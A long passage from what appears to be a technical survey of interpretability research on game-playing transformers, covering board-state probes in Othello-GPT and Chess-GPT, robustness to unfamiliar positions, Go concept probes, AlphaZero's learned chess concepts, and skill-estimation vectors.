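As the theory predicts, the direct part had no clear effect on useless squares, while the other two helped the network learn them. Circuit sharing seems to have contributed more than pre-caching, which means the network encodes a useless square more because it has learned to encode that square in general than because it will need the information later. These results come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares, where discs flip often, so the balance might differ near the edges.

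The weaker signal for squares the network does not need yet helps explain why Vafa and colleagues found an Othello network's internal board especially fragile when different positions allow the same next moves.

Pre-caching doesn't require planning, because a network can store information for later positions without predicting what those positions will contain. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most delayed effects were, if anything, less useful than others for predicting words several steps ahead.

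Both mechanisms depend on how transformers learn, not on random play, so they should also operate in networks trained on human games. But far fewer squares would be useless for predicting the next move in those games. A chess player may choose a move because of a bishop across the board, even if the bishop has no effect on which moves are legal, so the network gets a direct training signal to track the bishop. If Rofin and colleagues repeated their test on such a network, they should therefore find a smaller gap between squares that affect legality and squares that don't. They would also need to change their definition of a useful square, because it considers only which moves are legal and not how probable each one is.

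### One network, two sets of rules

*MetaOthello* extends the question of what a network tracks by training one network on random games from two versions of Othello. Each version supplied 20 million games, and nothing in the input identified which version a game came from.

In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If a player traps four discs, ordinary Othello flips all of them, while the variant leaves the middle two alone. The same list of moves can then be legal in both games and lead to different boards. The best prediction is a weighted average:

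p(move) = P(ordinary) × p(move | ordinary) + P(variant) × p(move | variant)

Suppose the two games are equally likely, with ten legal moves under the ordinary rules and eight under the variant's. A move legal in both should get a probability of 0.5/10 + 0.5/8, or about 0.11, and one legal only under the ordinary rules should get 0.05. To predict these probabilities well, the network needs some record of both boards.

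The network uses a shared board representation for the two games. The probe directions for the two games were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and they varied most on the squares where the two boards were most likely to differ. This fits the earlier finding that one game's probe vectors can edit the other game's board. An MLP in the fourth layer adds a signal on the squares where the boards conflict, and a single attention head in the fifth layer passes on information about which game is being played.

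The researchers tested this circuit by pushing it towards one game or the other while the moves so far were still legal in both. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello started with 48% of the probability given to moves legal in just one of the games. That share rose to 68% when they pushed one way and fell to 1% when they pushed the other. Pushing another head in the fifth layer in the same way had no effect. Removing the circuit still left 96.4% of the probability on legal moves, down from 99.9%, but it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to about 1.2%.

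The second variant differs much more from ordinary Othello. Players place discs next to their own, and trapped discs disappear. Out of 20 million random games, about 19,500 would still be legal under both sets of rules at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. When the researchers gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe read the ordinary board correctly on about 99% of squares and the variant's board on 67%. The network had in effect selected ordinary Othello in its early layers. Pushing the second layer towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%, but pushing the fifth layer, which had worked for the milder variant, had almost no effect.

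A network trained on human chess learns only one set of rules, but it faces a similar ambiguity about the players, since the same opening moves could come from a beginner or a master. It might handle this the same way, with one shared board and a small separate signal for who is playing. The network that learned the second variant encoded that game's board accurately in typical games, but not in sequences that almost never occurred in training. Many legal chess positions are similarly rare in human games because people avoid them, so a network that imitates people may also track the board poorly in those positions.

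## Does the learned game hold up in unfamiliar positions?

Networks that imitate people choose legal moves nearly all the time, but researchers usually measure this on games from the same collection as the training games. The test games are new, but they were played by similar people who used the same openings, had the same habits and avoided the same bad moves. We can't infer from a legal-move rate of 99.8% on such games what the network would do in a position that people never reach.

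*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how little a high rate of legal moves can prove. In its version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. To choose legally in the remaining positions too, it would have to count the discs in each column from the start.

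### Same board or different board?

Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations of a game instead of single moves. One test uses two move orders that reach the same board. In chess, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 lead to the same position with Black to move, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first move order, using only moves that it gives a probability above 1%. They then check the probabilities it gives the same moves after the second order. If any probability is 1% or below, the network fails on that pair.

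The other test compares two different boards, such as those after 1.a3 and 1.a4. Black has the same twenty legal replies on both, so the network's predictions of legal replies can't show whether it has told the boards apart. On White's next move, the pawn can advance to a5 only if it already stands on a4. The researchers look for the shortest continuations that are legal on one board and illegal on the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network's probabilities reflect, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

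They applied both tests to the two Othello-GPT networks of Li and colleagues:

| | Untrained | Human championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same board treated alike | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards: precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Different boards: recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

They also had each network play whole games in which they replaced some of its moves with random legal moves. Without replacements, both networks played every game legally. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, only 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal, and with a 10% chance, only 5% did. The random-game network stayed legal in at least 97% of games at every replacement rate up to 50%.

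The 1% result understates how often games with a replaced move end in an illegal one. A game has about 60 moves, so about 55% of games (0.99⁶⁰) would contain no replacement. Most of the rest must therefore have ended in an illegal move.

The error rates that Li and colleagues reported for the two networks already differed widely, although Vafa and colleagues write that earlier tests had made the networks look similar. The new tests show how poorly the weaker network performs after small departures from normal play. They can't show that human play is the cause, because that network also had about 180 times fewer training games.

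### Illegal, or merely bad?

Strong players almost never put a queen where a pawn can take it without the opponent losing anything in return, so training on their games does little to teach a network to distinguish that legal move from an illegal one.

That reason is weak, as the loss formula shows. Suppose people play some terrible move once in 10,000 times. A network that gives it a tenth of that probability adds only about 0.00014 to its average loss in that position. When moves are chosen at random from ten legal ones, the same tenfold underestimate of one move adds about 0.14, roughly a thousand times as much.

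This also affects how to read the scores in the table. The tests count a move as rejected if the network gives it a probability of 1% or less. An excellent imitator would have lower recall as a result, because it would give probabilities that low to many legal moves that people seldom play.

The same-board test can also penalize a network for imitating players well. The order 1.Nf3 e5 lets White's knight take a pawn for free, so it suggests a weak or careless player. A good imitator should then predict somewhat different moves than after 1.e4 e5, even though the board ends up the same. But if a move's probability drops from 1.5% to 0.5%, the network fails the pair. The score of 0.00 therefore understates how much the championship network connects the two move orders. The championship network also did very badly on the replacement test, which doesn't have this problem because it counts only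 whether the network's chosen moves are legal.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. With 10% of the turns replaced at random, a network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route only 8% of the time, while one trained on random walks nearly always did. Shortest routes, like good chess games, leave out most of what is possible. However, the random-walk training set was again much larger.

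### Boards that allow the same moves

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, far more than the human collection contains, so the games were presumably random. The transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time.

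The researchers then created 100 small tasks. For each task, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 examples, and had it label other positions. A network that relied on the board would give two move orders the same label whenever they led to the same board. Over many tasks, it would also label different boards independently. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for labeling the same board consistently and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had made the network more likely to confuse different boards.

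The transformer was worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.63 when they didn't. The other four designs also scored lower when the legal moves matched. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board, the networks' boards often had some wrong squares but still implied the right set of legal moves. This fits the finding that training gives a weaker signal for squares that don't affect the next move.

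These results don't necessarily contradict the near-perfect scores of the random-game network in the 2024 study, because the two studies measured different things. The 2024 study looked at the moves a network predicts, while this one looked at what a network learns most readily when given a new task. This one also used only sequences of up to ten moves, all reorderings of a single opening, so it provides little evidence about the middle of a game.

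In another experiment from the same study, the researchers trained the networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board, which doesn't directly determine the legal moves. The transformer that had learned Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The Othello-trained model evidently had useful information about the whole board, even though it didn't sort positions by board in the small tasks.

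### An opponent that looks for mistakes

A network is sound if it never chooses an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. This definition ignores which other moves the network considers possible, so it needs no 1% threshold. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard partly because theoretical results show that a set of rules can't be learned exactly from examples alone, while soundness is achievable in principle. Chess has too many legal sequences to check them all, but a single illegal move after a legal sequence proves that a network is unsound.

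To find counterexamples, they built an opponent that plays White and makes only legal moves. For each legal move w, it computes

f(w) = the highest probability the network gives to any illegal reply to w

and then plays the move with the highest f. Suppose the network's likeliest illegal reply has a probability of 0.02 after one move and 0.30 after another. The opponent plays the second. It wins the contest if the network's top-ranked reply is ever illegal, or if the network wrongly predicts that the game is over.

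None of the 24 networks they trained was sound. The one trained on 16 million Lichess games looked the most reliable when games began with ten moves copied from the training set. It did much worse when they began with random legal moves:

| How the game began | Failures against random moves | Failures against the mistake-seeking opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 11% | 39% |
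| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network had seemed reliable because its games kept returning to positions like those in its training games. It plays half the moves itself and concentrates on a few sensible ones, which tend to lead to such positions. After sixty random moves, the position is so unfamiliar that the network's own good moves can't quickly bring the game back to familiar ones.

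Some of the increase might come from the longer list of moves the network has to follow, but probably not most of it, since the Lichess games average about 70 moves and the network handles them well. A comparison with games that began with 60 moves from human play would show how much of the increase comes from length.

They also tried an opponent that always played the legal move to which the chess network gave the lowest probability, a method taken from Vafa and colleagues. The network failed in only about 7% of games that began from familiar openings, even though the opponent chose all of White's moves. The championship Othello network could hardly finish a legal game when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves. Both networks trained on human games, but the chess network had over 100 times as many, which is probably an important reason it was more robust.

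### Human and random games in equal numbers

When Balogh and Jelasity used 500,000 training games of each kind, the human-game network failed less often against an opponent that moved at random. However, that total combines illegal moves with wrong predictions that the game had ended, and separating the two changes the picture:

| | 500,000 human games | 500,000 random games |
|---|---|---|
| **Against random moves** | | |
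| All failures | 82% | 95% |
| Illegal move | 72% | 61% |
| Wrongly ended the game | 4% | 25% |
| **Against the network's own preferred moves** | | |
| All failures | 51% | 42% |
| Illegal move | 48% | 27% |
| Wrongly ended the game | 3% | 14% |

(Some failures against random moves fall into neither category. They may be outputs that aren't moves at all.)

Given the same number of training games, the network trained on human play made illegal moves more often than the one trained on random play, against both opponents. The comparison slightly favours random play, because random games are longer and contained about 29% more moves in total. Each network also started from the kind of openings it had trained on, so the two did not face the same positions.

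With the largest training sets, the network trained on 16 million human games failed more often than the one trained on 10 million random games when White played each network's top-ranked moves. But the human-game network made an illegal move in only 3% of games, compared with 6% for the other. Most of its failures were false endings. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, usually because someone resigns, so the network had learned that a game can end at almost any time.

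Counting failures per game also favors a network that wins quickly, because it plays fewer moves. Against random moves, the large human-game network's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, probably because it soon checkmated its opponent, while the random-game network's lasted about 107. The large human-game network made an illegal move in 4.9% of games and the random-game network in 9.3%, but both made roughly one illegal move per 1,000 moves. The rate was about ten times higher for the network trained on 500,000 human games. The amount of training data seems to matter more for following the rules of chess than whether the games came from people.

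Othello networks seem to do better with human games than with random ones. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven network designs on as few as 2,000 games of each kind. GPT-2 chose an illegal move about half the time with either kind, and the other six designs made fewer errors with human games. After training on 20,000 games, GPT-2 had an error rate of 35% for human games and 71% for random ones when it had to produce two moves in a row. But each network was tested only on the kind of game it had trained on.

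Balogh and Jelasity also tried to remove the confusion between illegal and bad moves. They trained networks on the same human games but replaced the move played with an equal probability for every legal move, which gave the networks complete information about which moves were legal. Surprisingly, the Lichess version failed in 91% of games against random moves, compared with 11% for ordinary imitation.

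Much of this is related to game length. A network trained to treat all legal moves alike doesn't favor moves that lead to checkmate, and its games lasted about 132 moves after the opening. The training games had at most 150 moves, and the networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point. Per move, this network's rate of recorded illegal moves was close to the ordinary imitator's. Learning which unplayed moves are legal therefore brought no obvious improvement here, so the lack of that information in human games can't be the only source of illegal moves.

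The most common mistakes were trying to move a piece that couldn't move, perhaps because it was blocked or the king was in check, and making errors such as jumping over another piece. Networks trained on large collections of human games had the most trouble with pawns, while those trained on random games mostly mishandled the king. A network could make any of these errors because it had lost track of the position, or because it had tracked the position correctly but misapplied a rule.

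### Can a network register a broken rule?

Cao and colleagues examined what happens inside Othello-GPT when another player breaks the rules. They used the network trained on random games, which is very reliable when it always plays its top-ranked move. When they instead sampled moves in proportion to its probabilities, 115 of 1,000 games contained an illegal move, because a tiny probability of error on each move adds up over a game.

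The main experiment used legal games with one move replaced by an illegal one. A linear probe on the network's activations at that move could tell legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Another probe sorted the moves into four classes: legal, played on an occupied square, failing to trap any disc, and legal only for the other player. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

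The probe had most difficulty with occupied squares, which is odd because recognising them doesn't require tracking the state of the board. The network's vocabulary leaves out the four central squares, so a move to an occupied square always repeats a move earlier in the list. This check may be of little use to the network, since no square appears twice in its training games.

Cao and colleagues also looked for a sign of rule-breaking that needs no labelled examples. They measured how far the residual stream vector travels from one move to the next:

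dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

One test for illegal moves used the distance between the model's activation vectors before and after each move. Researchers compared each distance with the usual one at that stage of a legal game, then compared the four distances starting at the suspect move with the four before it. After an illegal move, the distances tended to be smaller than usual. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time, or 75% when applied to the features of a sparse autoencoder. At the best threshold on the original activations, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones.

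The network's activations therefore contain information about the violation, although the experiment doesn't show that this information affects its later moves. The same experiment would reveal more on a network trained on human games. Every legal move is equally likely in random play, so only illegal moves are unexpected, whereas in human play terrible legal moves are unexpected too. If a probe could separate illegal moves from terrible legal ones in such a network, the network would have learned a distinction for which its training games give little evidence.

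### Do people do any better?

People also play worse in random positions, because their experience of normal games helps them less and a plan that usually works may make no sense. That could make the comparison seem unfair, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. Someone who knows the rules and can see the board can check that a bishop's path is clear, however strange the position is.

Move-only networks don't receive the board as input, however, so the fair comparison is with a person who hears 60 random chess moves and must then name a legal one without looking at a board. Many people would fail, including some who know the rules perfectly but have lost track of the pieces. This weakens the claim that illegal moves prove a network hasn't learned the rules.

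It doesn't excuse every failure. The probes of the final layer showed that the Lichess network sometimes made moves that were illegal on the board it had encoded. A person with the right board in mind would seldom do that. Poor play in strange positions is also avoidable for a network that receives only moves, because the Othello network trained on random games handled replaced moves almost perfectly.

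In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found that a chess network with 270 million parameters consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from its training data. It also found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. Early in training it learned to move only its own pieces, which suggests that it learned the rules in parts that it could recombine. Transformers can evidently learn chess rules that carry over to new positions. These results don't show whether a network can also track the pieces through a long, senseless list of moves, which a network that receives the board as input never has to do.

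A direct test would give the same random positions to Maia-3, which receives the board as input, and to Chess-GPT, which doesn't. Strong players would attempt the same positions with and without a board. The test would have to count Maia-3's top-ranked move before any filter removes illegal ones. If Maia-3 made legal moves while Chess-GPT and the players without a board did not, the main weakness would be in tracking the board. If Maia-3 also made illegal moves, its ability to follow the rules would depend on the positions that people usually reach.

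## Which game concepts do imitators encode, and do they come from people or from the game?

Chess players look for pins and forks (where one piece attacks two others at once), and they judge how exposed each king is. These concepts aren't in the rules. They summarize the position in ways that help a player choose among legal moves, so computing them should also help a network predict which move a person will choose.

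If an imitator encodes forks, it may have absorbed a human way of seeing the game. Alternatively, people may have a concept of forks only because the rules make forks effective, in which case any strong player would develop one. Networks that learned by self-play, without any human games, help to separate the two explanations.

### Tactics in a network that reads only moves

Karvonen and colleagues tested Chess-GPT for a list of such properties, using its activations after the sixth of eight layers. The table shows F1 scores for some of them. The autoencoder column gives the score of the single feature that best matched each property.

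| Property of the position | Linear probe | Best autoencoder feature | Linear probe, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player still has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Squares the opponent attacks | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
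| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The notation marks each check with a plus sign, which makes the perfect score for check less impressive. The untrained network does well on the bishops, probably because players usually still have both bishops early in the game and the move number is easy to read. Forks and pins have no such shortcut, and training raised their scores from almost nothing to about two thirds.

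Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Chess-GPT doesn't represent the low-scoring properties linearly, and leave open whether it represents them in some other way. The scores may also be low because F1 penalizes false positives heavily when a property is rare. Suppose 20 positions in 1,000 contain a fork, and a probe finds all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It classifies 98% of positions correctly, but about half the positions it flags have no fork, so its F1 score is only 0.67.

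The autoencoders did worse than the probes on nearly everything. To measure how much of the board the autoencoders had captured, the team used 1,000 games to find features that were at least 95% reliable as signs of a particular piece on a particular square. They then rebuilt the positions in another 1,000 games from those features alone. The reconstructions scored 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, compared with 0.01 and 0.08 for autoencoders trained on untrained networks. But the best single feature for each piece and square scored only about 0.5 on average in both games. Many features stand for a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates each piece but misses most positions where only one of them is present.

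For forks, even the rebuilding method scored only 0.13, so hardly any features reliably indicated one. But a few features seemed to capture a tactical idea in general form. One was active when a player could block a diagonal check with a piece that would then be pinned, and this held for any piece anywhere on the board. The team tested no strategic properties in Othello, because the Othello network had learned from random games.

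### Features on single squares

The Maia networks receive the board as input, so they can use all their layers to compute features beyond the board position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) probed Maia-2 for 172 chess concepts and reached an average accuracy of about 96%. Monroe and colleagues searched Maia-3 for concepts without choosing them in advance.

Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. A transcoder uses its features to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. Each transcoder feature therefore describes a step in the computation. Features read at the fourth layer help predict the output of both layers' MLPs, while features read at the fifth help predict only the fifth layer's.

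The transcoder has 8,192 features. Each of Maia-3's tokens represents one square, so researchers can see which square a feature responds to as well as which positions. This helped the team understand some features that had looked meaningless when they compared whole positions. One feature marks an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop. Others mark a square from which the player's knight could give check, a square next to the enemy king that the player's pawn controls, and an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back row.

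Monroe and colleagues call the features highly interpretable. They annotated the first features in each layer, which is effectively a random sample because the order is arbitrary. Of the 38 annotations they list, six say "not interpretable" and a seventh is only partly clear. They based each label on the positions where the feature was most active, and features often look more consistent there than at lower activity. Unlike Karvonen and colleagues, they didn't score the labels against the known board. A feature labelled "pinned knight" might therefore miss many pinned knights or respond to other things.

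The labels also don't show that Maia-3 uses the features. Some evidence of use comes from earlier work that Litman summarises, in which removing attention heads one at a time from the smallest Maia-3 revealed one that suppresses "aimless" knight moves.

Maia-3's attention also separates the geometry of the board from what is happening on it. For a given square, the content part of the attention score (the q · k term) and the geometric bias each produce a list of 64 numbers, one for every square it might draw information from. Monroe and colleagues compared these lists across 30,000 human blitz positions:

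| Average correlation | Geometric part | Content part |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The geometric part depends mostly on where a square is, much as a rook on c1 always moves along the same row and column. The content part depends mostly on how the pieces are arranged, and it picks out nearly the same important squares regardless of which square the model is processing. The design encourages this split, but the model developed it through training.

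The geometry is not specific to people. In the version of the network that Monroe and colleagues trained on self-play games, one head's bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and narrows to the king's moves near the end, when few other pieces are left.

### The vocabulary of Go commentators

Go allows a more direct comparison. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, ran the same probes on an imitator and on a network trained by self-play. The imitator uses Clark and Storkey's convolutional design and learned from 228,000 games. Its rating on a public server settled at 1 kyu, a strong amateur level. The self-play network, ELF OpenGo, is an open-source program similar to AlphaZero and plays far better.

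The labels came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a site where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games in English, move by move. Tomlin and colleagues collected 10,000 games and kept the 9,524 played on a full-size board. These games had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. For each of the 30 most frequent Go terms, the team trained a linear probe to predict from a network's activations for a position whether the comment on that position used the term. They also trained probes for 60 ordinary English words as a control.

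The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen comment that uses the term above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Tomlin and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and kept the best result.

| Term | Meaning | Imitator | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
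| joseki | standard sequence of moves, usually in a corner | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | capture that the players could repeat for ever | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| reading | working out a sequence in advance | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| atari | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | empty space surrounded by one colour | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| overplay | move that is too aggressive | 0.64 | 0.70 |
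| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Most scores are modest, with averages of 0.68 for the imitator and 0.70 for the self-play network. Comments are noisy labels, because a reviewer may discuss something that never happened or leave out what both players can already see. Even so, the probes predicted Go terms significantly better than ordinary words. They also predicted Go terms better from the imitator than from an untrained network of the same design (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). The p-value shows that this difference is reliable but doesn't measure its size.

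The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across words, but much of this could come from the words themselves rather than from shared concepts. "Up" would be hard to predict from any network because it has many everyday uses. "Fuseki", "pincer" and "joseki" belong mainly to the opening, and "fuseki" would be easy to predict from any network that preserved the number of stones on the board. A high score also doesn't require a Go concept, since the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly every Go term. A more informative comparison would subtract the untrained network's score for each word before calculating the correlation.

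The differences are just as hard to interpret. The self-play network scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, with the widest gaps for ko, eye and overplay. Tomlin and colleagues point out that the two networks receive different inputs. The self-play network's input includes earlier positions, which may help with ko, since a ko fight consists of recent captures. The imitator's input includes the number of liberties (adjacent empty points) each group of stones has, up to a limit, and a group in atari has exactly one. That should have made atari easier to read from the imitator, but the imitator scored lower on it. The self-play network's greater playing strength might explain this and the gap for overplay, but the study can't separate strength from the type of training.

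Both networks encoded the concepts in similar layers. Besides the commentators' 30 terms, Tomlin and colleagues wrote programs to detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders directly from the stones. Probes identified these patterns very accurately, with an average AUC of 0.96 for the imitator and 0.98 for the self-play network. They worked best on these patterns in early layers and on the commentators' terms in middle and late layers. Both networks therefore seem to compute simple shapes first and then concepts closer to what a reviewer would remark on.

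Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to read. In a ladder, one player keeps putting a group in atari and the other keeps extending it, so the chase runs diagonally across the board and a single distant stone can decide the outcome. Human beginners learn this early. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often got ladders wrong. The forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* quotes a passage from the ELF OpenGo developers' paper, which says that self-play networks learn ladders very late and that ELF OpenGo still made mistakes in a set of 100 test ladders near the end of its training.

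Tomlin and colleagues' imitator often misplayed ladders too. Its training games may have contained few complete ladders, because players who can see how a ladder will end rarely play it out. But the self-play network also had trouble with ladders, and its training games did not have this shortage, so the cause is more likely to be the convolutional design the two networks share. A person can follow the zigzag one step at a time, while a convolutional network has to carry information across the whole board in a fixed number of layers. The concepts a network encodes therefore depend on its architecture as well as on the game and the people it copies.

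### The same concepts without human games

The strongest evidence that shared concepts come from the game is AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed each of the network's 20 main layers at many points during a million training steps. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of the engine Stockfish 8, such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and defined another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. As controls, they trained some probes to read the concepts from the network's raw input and others to predict random numbers.

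Probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw input, and their accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, a linear probe at the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with higher accuracy in later layers.

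The concepts also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of who was winning. When McGrath and colleagues predicted this evaluation using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the piece values that chess books teach. Piece counts began to help predict the evaluation at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in evaluating king safety.

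Some human concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to read from any layer. The researchers also chose the list of concepts to test, so they could find only concepts that people already had. And a probe can succeed by detecting something that correlates with a concept rather than the concept itself.

Still, the result removes one reason to think that an imitator's concepts are distinctively human. Material, king safety and mating threats are useful to anyone who plays chess well. If a network that never saw a human game encodes them, finding them in Maia-3 doesn't show that Maia-3 inherited them from people.

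AlphaZero shows that a network can learn these concepts without human games, but it doesn't show how an imitator learns them. An imitator learns about the game almost entirely through people's moves. If people understood forks but never played them, computing forks would do little to help a network predict their moves. In that sense the concept reaches the network from people, even if it originates in the rules.

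Self-play may also produce concepts that human games lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran AlphaZero on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, and counted how many independent dimensions the inputs and activations covered. The inputs covered 728 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games, but in the last layer before the network splits into its move and value outputs, the activations covered 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games.

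Schut and colleagues took this gap of about 5% as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. The gap might also exist because the network had trained on games like its own and so distinguished more finely between them. But the team then selected concepts that appeared more clearly in AlphaZero's games and showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who all got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in related positions. Human players can therefore learn an idea that is missing from human games, but an imitator trained on those games would have little opportunity to learn it.

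### How to find a human contribution

When a position has several good moves, people can settle on one by convention. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the four networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Two of the networks gave 3...a6 a probability of more than 85%, and the other two gave 3...Nf6 almost 90% or more. The researchers see no major theoretical difference between the moves, so the networks' preferences were probably due to chance. An imitator would instead prefer whichever move was popular among the players in its training games.

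Human opening preferences also developed differently from AlphaZero's. In recorded games from before 1800, White almost always began with 1.e4, and first moves became more varied over the following centuries. AlphaZero started out playing all twenty possible first moves about equally often and favored fewer of them as it trained.

Joseki should be a good place to look for convention in Go, since players learn these sequences from books and teachers. The equal scores of 0.87 don't show whether the self-play network encodes them, because a probe only has to recognise positions where a reviewer might mention joseki. A better test would use pairs of corner sequences that a strong engine rates as equally good, only one of which is standard among human players. If probes could distinguish new examples of the two kinds in an imitator but not in a self-play network, the imitator would have learned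 the convention.

Imitators' behaviour shows that they learn something about people. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues found that Maia predicts human moves better than Leela, though the two share a design. But this doesn't require new concepts, because both networks might encode the same threats and weaknesses, with Maia giving them the weight that people do. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in a similar way, with people having fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a given position and AlphaZero applying them more freely.

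Comparing existing pairs of networks can't show whether a concept comes from people or from the game, because their training games differ in which positions occur as well as in who chose the moves. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train two networks of the same design on the same positions, one to predict the human's move and the other to predict a strong engine's. They would repeat this with several sets of random initial weights, since even two self-play networks can differ by chance. They would then train a transcoder on each imitator and check which of its features they could predict from the engine-trained networks' activations.

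Any feature that they could not predict, and that appeared in every imitator, might come from people. It might mark a kind of threat that people often overlook, or a move that looks natural but fails. The last step would be to suppress the feature. If the imitator then matched fewer human moves but played no worse, the feature would reflect how people play rather than how to win at chess.

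## Does the model know how strong the players are, and does it know better moves than it plays?

Games between people contain information about how good the players are, which randomly generated games lack. A network that predicts human moves can lower its loss by estimating the players' skill. Suppose that in some position 80% of strong players and 40% of weak ones find the right move, and everyone else makes the same mistake. If half the games come from each group, a network that can't tell the groups apart does best by giving the right move a probability of 0.60, for an average loss of 0.67. Telling them apart can lower the average loss to 0.59.

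Chess-GPT doesn't receive ratings, so any sign of the players' strength in its activations must come from how they played.

When a network trained to imitate weak players ranks a blunder first, it may have no information that points to a better move, or it may have that information but still rank the blunder first because a weak player would probably choose it. Researchers can investigate this by checking whether the network's activations contain enough information to pick the better move.

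### Estimating strength from the moves

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating from Chess-GPT's activations between turns 25 and 35, because a few opening moves reveal little about a player's strength. The estimates were off by 150 points on average. But a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most players in the collection were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range is usually close.

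A clearer test used only players rated below 1550 or above 2050, and the probe had to tell the two groups apart. It was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer network and 88.6% for the 8-layer one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% for untrained copies. Training had therefore added a good deal of information about the players' strength, although the networks were given no explicit information about it.

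The skill probe worked best at the final layer, whereas the board was easiest to read at layer 12 of 16 in the larger network. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate influences the choice of move in the late layers. Probes on untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which nobody has explained, so part of the rise in the trained networks may not come from what they learned.

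### Adding a skill vector

To find out whether Chess-GPT uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones, again between turns 25 and 35. The difference between the averages is the skill vector:

v = (average x for strong players) − (average x for weak players)

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the residual stream vector, and α sets the size and direction of the edit. A positive α should make the network imitate stronger players, and a negative α weaker ones. Karvonen applied the edit at several layers and to every character of the game. He kept α small enough that more than 98% of moves stayed legal, because a large edit makes the network output illegal moves and random characters.

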